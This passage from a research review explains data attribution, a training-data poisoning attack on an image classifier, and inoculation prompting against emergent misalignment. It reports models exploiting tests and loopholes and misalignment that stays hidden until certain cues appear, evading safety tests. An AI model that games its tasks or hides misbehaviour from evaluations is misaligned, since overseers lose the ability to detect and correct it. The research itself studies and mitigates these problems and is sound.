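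So prediction is possible despite sensitivity to data, at least when developers can choose a smoother training procedure. But these tests cover only small random deletions and changes in loss. A developer worried about bad medical advice would want to remove all of it from the training data at once, and the effects of many similar examples may combine in ways that the estimate misses. Each prediction also applies to only one run, so a developer has to repeat the calculation for several seeds and average the results to estimate the typical effect of a deletion.

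The calculation also takes three to five times as much computation as training for every test question. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the total. One backward calculation can handle any weighted mixture of questions, so the paper uses a few well-chosen mixtures to estimate the influences for all the questions. Its methods did better than the existing alternatives on the same image classifier and on a language model with 92 million weights. *GUILD* (2026) applies MAGIC to imitation learning, where a program learns from recorded demonstrations, to estimate how each demonstration affects performance on the target task.

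Researchers can also use metagradients to choose changes to the training data. Engstrom and colleagues altered a small fraction of the CIFAR-10 training images to lower accuracy as much as possible, and it fell from 92% to 78%. The best previous attack had lowered it to 91%. The best and worst of Jordan's 60,000 long runs, also on CIFAR-10, differed by only about one percentage point. Deliberate changes to the data can therefore produce results that a developer would practically never get by trying new seeds.

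### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Developers can sometimes limit what a model learns from flawed data without removing any of it. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leave it out when people use the model. Two 2025 papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* tested the idea at about the same time, one by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues and the other by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues.

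Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Normally the model learns both habits. When each training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. When the prompts instead began with an instruction about capitals, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

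The likely reason is that the instruction leaves the model with less to learn, much as learning one feature can weaken the training signal for another. Suppose the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1% without the instruction and 95% with it. The instruction then reduces the training push towards Spanish from 0.99 to 0.05, while the push towards capitals hardly changes.

Another experiment supports this explanation. Tan and colleagues first taught a Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The same method had a weaker effect with a character called Alice, who writes in capitals.

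Inoculation with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also greatly reduced emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code, on answers that exploit tests, and on odd artistic tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model trained on insecure code still wrote it, so the instruction had kept the behaviour from spreading without preventing the model from learning the task. A similar-looking instruction that mentioned writing code, but not any flaw in it, had no such effect.

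Wichers and colleagues tested four other kinds of flawed data, mostly with at least five seeds each. In one test, a model learned to score restaurant reviews from data in which every review that mentioned the ambience was positive and every other review was negative or neutral. They then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. An instruction describing the shortcut of relying on ambience recovered most of the accuracy lost to it. In another test, they trained a model only on programs written to pass one visible test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often after training than before.

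The exact wording of an instruction can matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's tendency to agree with users' mistakes, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Before training, developers can screen instructions by checking how strongly each one brings out the behaviour. In four tests, the correlation between this strength and how well the instruction worked ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The check fails if the model doesn't follow the instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts meant to elicit bad advice or broad misalignment often didn't, possibly because the models refused. The best of ten rewordings asked the model to play a villainous adviser.

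Wichers and colleagues also saw early signs that the protection weakens with longer training. Inoculation made two of their six models more likely to misbehave when asked to. The developer also has to know which behaviour to name, and nobody at OpenAI would have thought to name goblins when training GPT-5.1.

### Removed, or only hidden?

A more serious worry is that the behaviour may still be there and appear only under certain prompts. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction about writing code, with no mention of malice, could bring back broad misalignment in their inoculated models. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) explains why this might happen. A model can lower its training loss by changing how it behaves in general, or by learning to behave badly only when certain cues are present. Inoculation reduces the general change, but the model can still behave badly when it sees the cues.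 A safety test without those cues would then miss the problem.

Results from reinforcement learning are more encouraging but harder to interpret. Anthropic researchers used a form of inoculation when they told a model that it was allowed to exploit its tasks. According to *Conditional misalignment*, this reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using the technique to train Claude. Golechha and colleagues, however, found no measurable benefit in their models.

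In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models exploited a loophole nearly every time while the training prompt contained an instruction that hinted at it, and almost never once the researchers removed the instruction. This comparison doesn't show what happens when a user's prompt merely resembles the instruction.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested how models respond to prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt. The researchers taught models an invented word for quarantined training data and used it in the inoculation prompts. Afterwards, every new prompt that contained the word made the model more misaligned. Prompts that negated the instruction, or replaced the word with an English synonym, often had the same effect, though its strength varied widely between seeds. Even when inoculation works on average, a developer can't assume that the same prompts will trigger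 misalignment in a model trained with a new seed.

### What a developer can know before training

The Greek study gives a good idea of which results are predictable. The seed that lowered accuracy by more than seven points hardly affected how the model reasoned. With all three seeds, the model reasoned in Greek, which the original model had not done once in 1,000 answers, and its reasoning was typically 132 to 152 words long. Every run learned to reason in Greek because the training examples all pushed towards it. The similar lengths are better evidence of stability than the language is, because the language had no room to vary once every run had fully learned to use Greek.

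A developer can predict with some confidence that a model will learn what nearly all its training examples demonstrate. Broad side effects are partly predictable if someone has already seen them with similar data. Zhang and colleagues could estimate from the original model's activity which questions would get the worst answers. A longer warm-up makes the outcome less sensitive to small disturbances, but it doesn't reveal what the outcome will be.

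Developers can still learn other results only by training the model, often several times. These include which of two equally good rules it will follow, which individual questions it will get wrong, and which cues will bring back a behaviour that training seemed to have removed. Developers can reduce the cost by watching for abnormal weights and testing saved copies during training, but these checks find only problems that someone has thought to test for.
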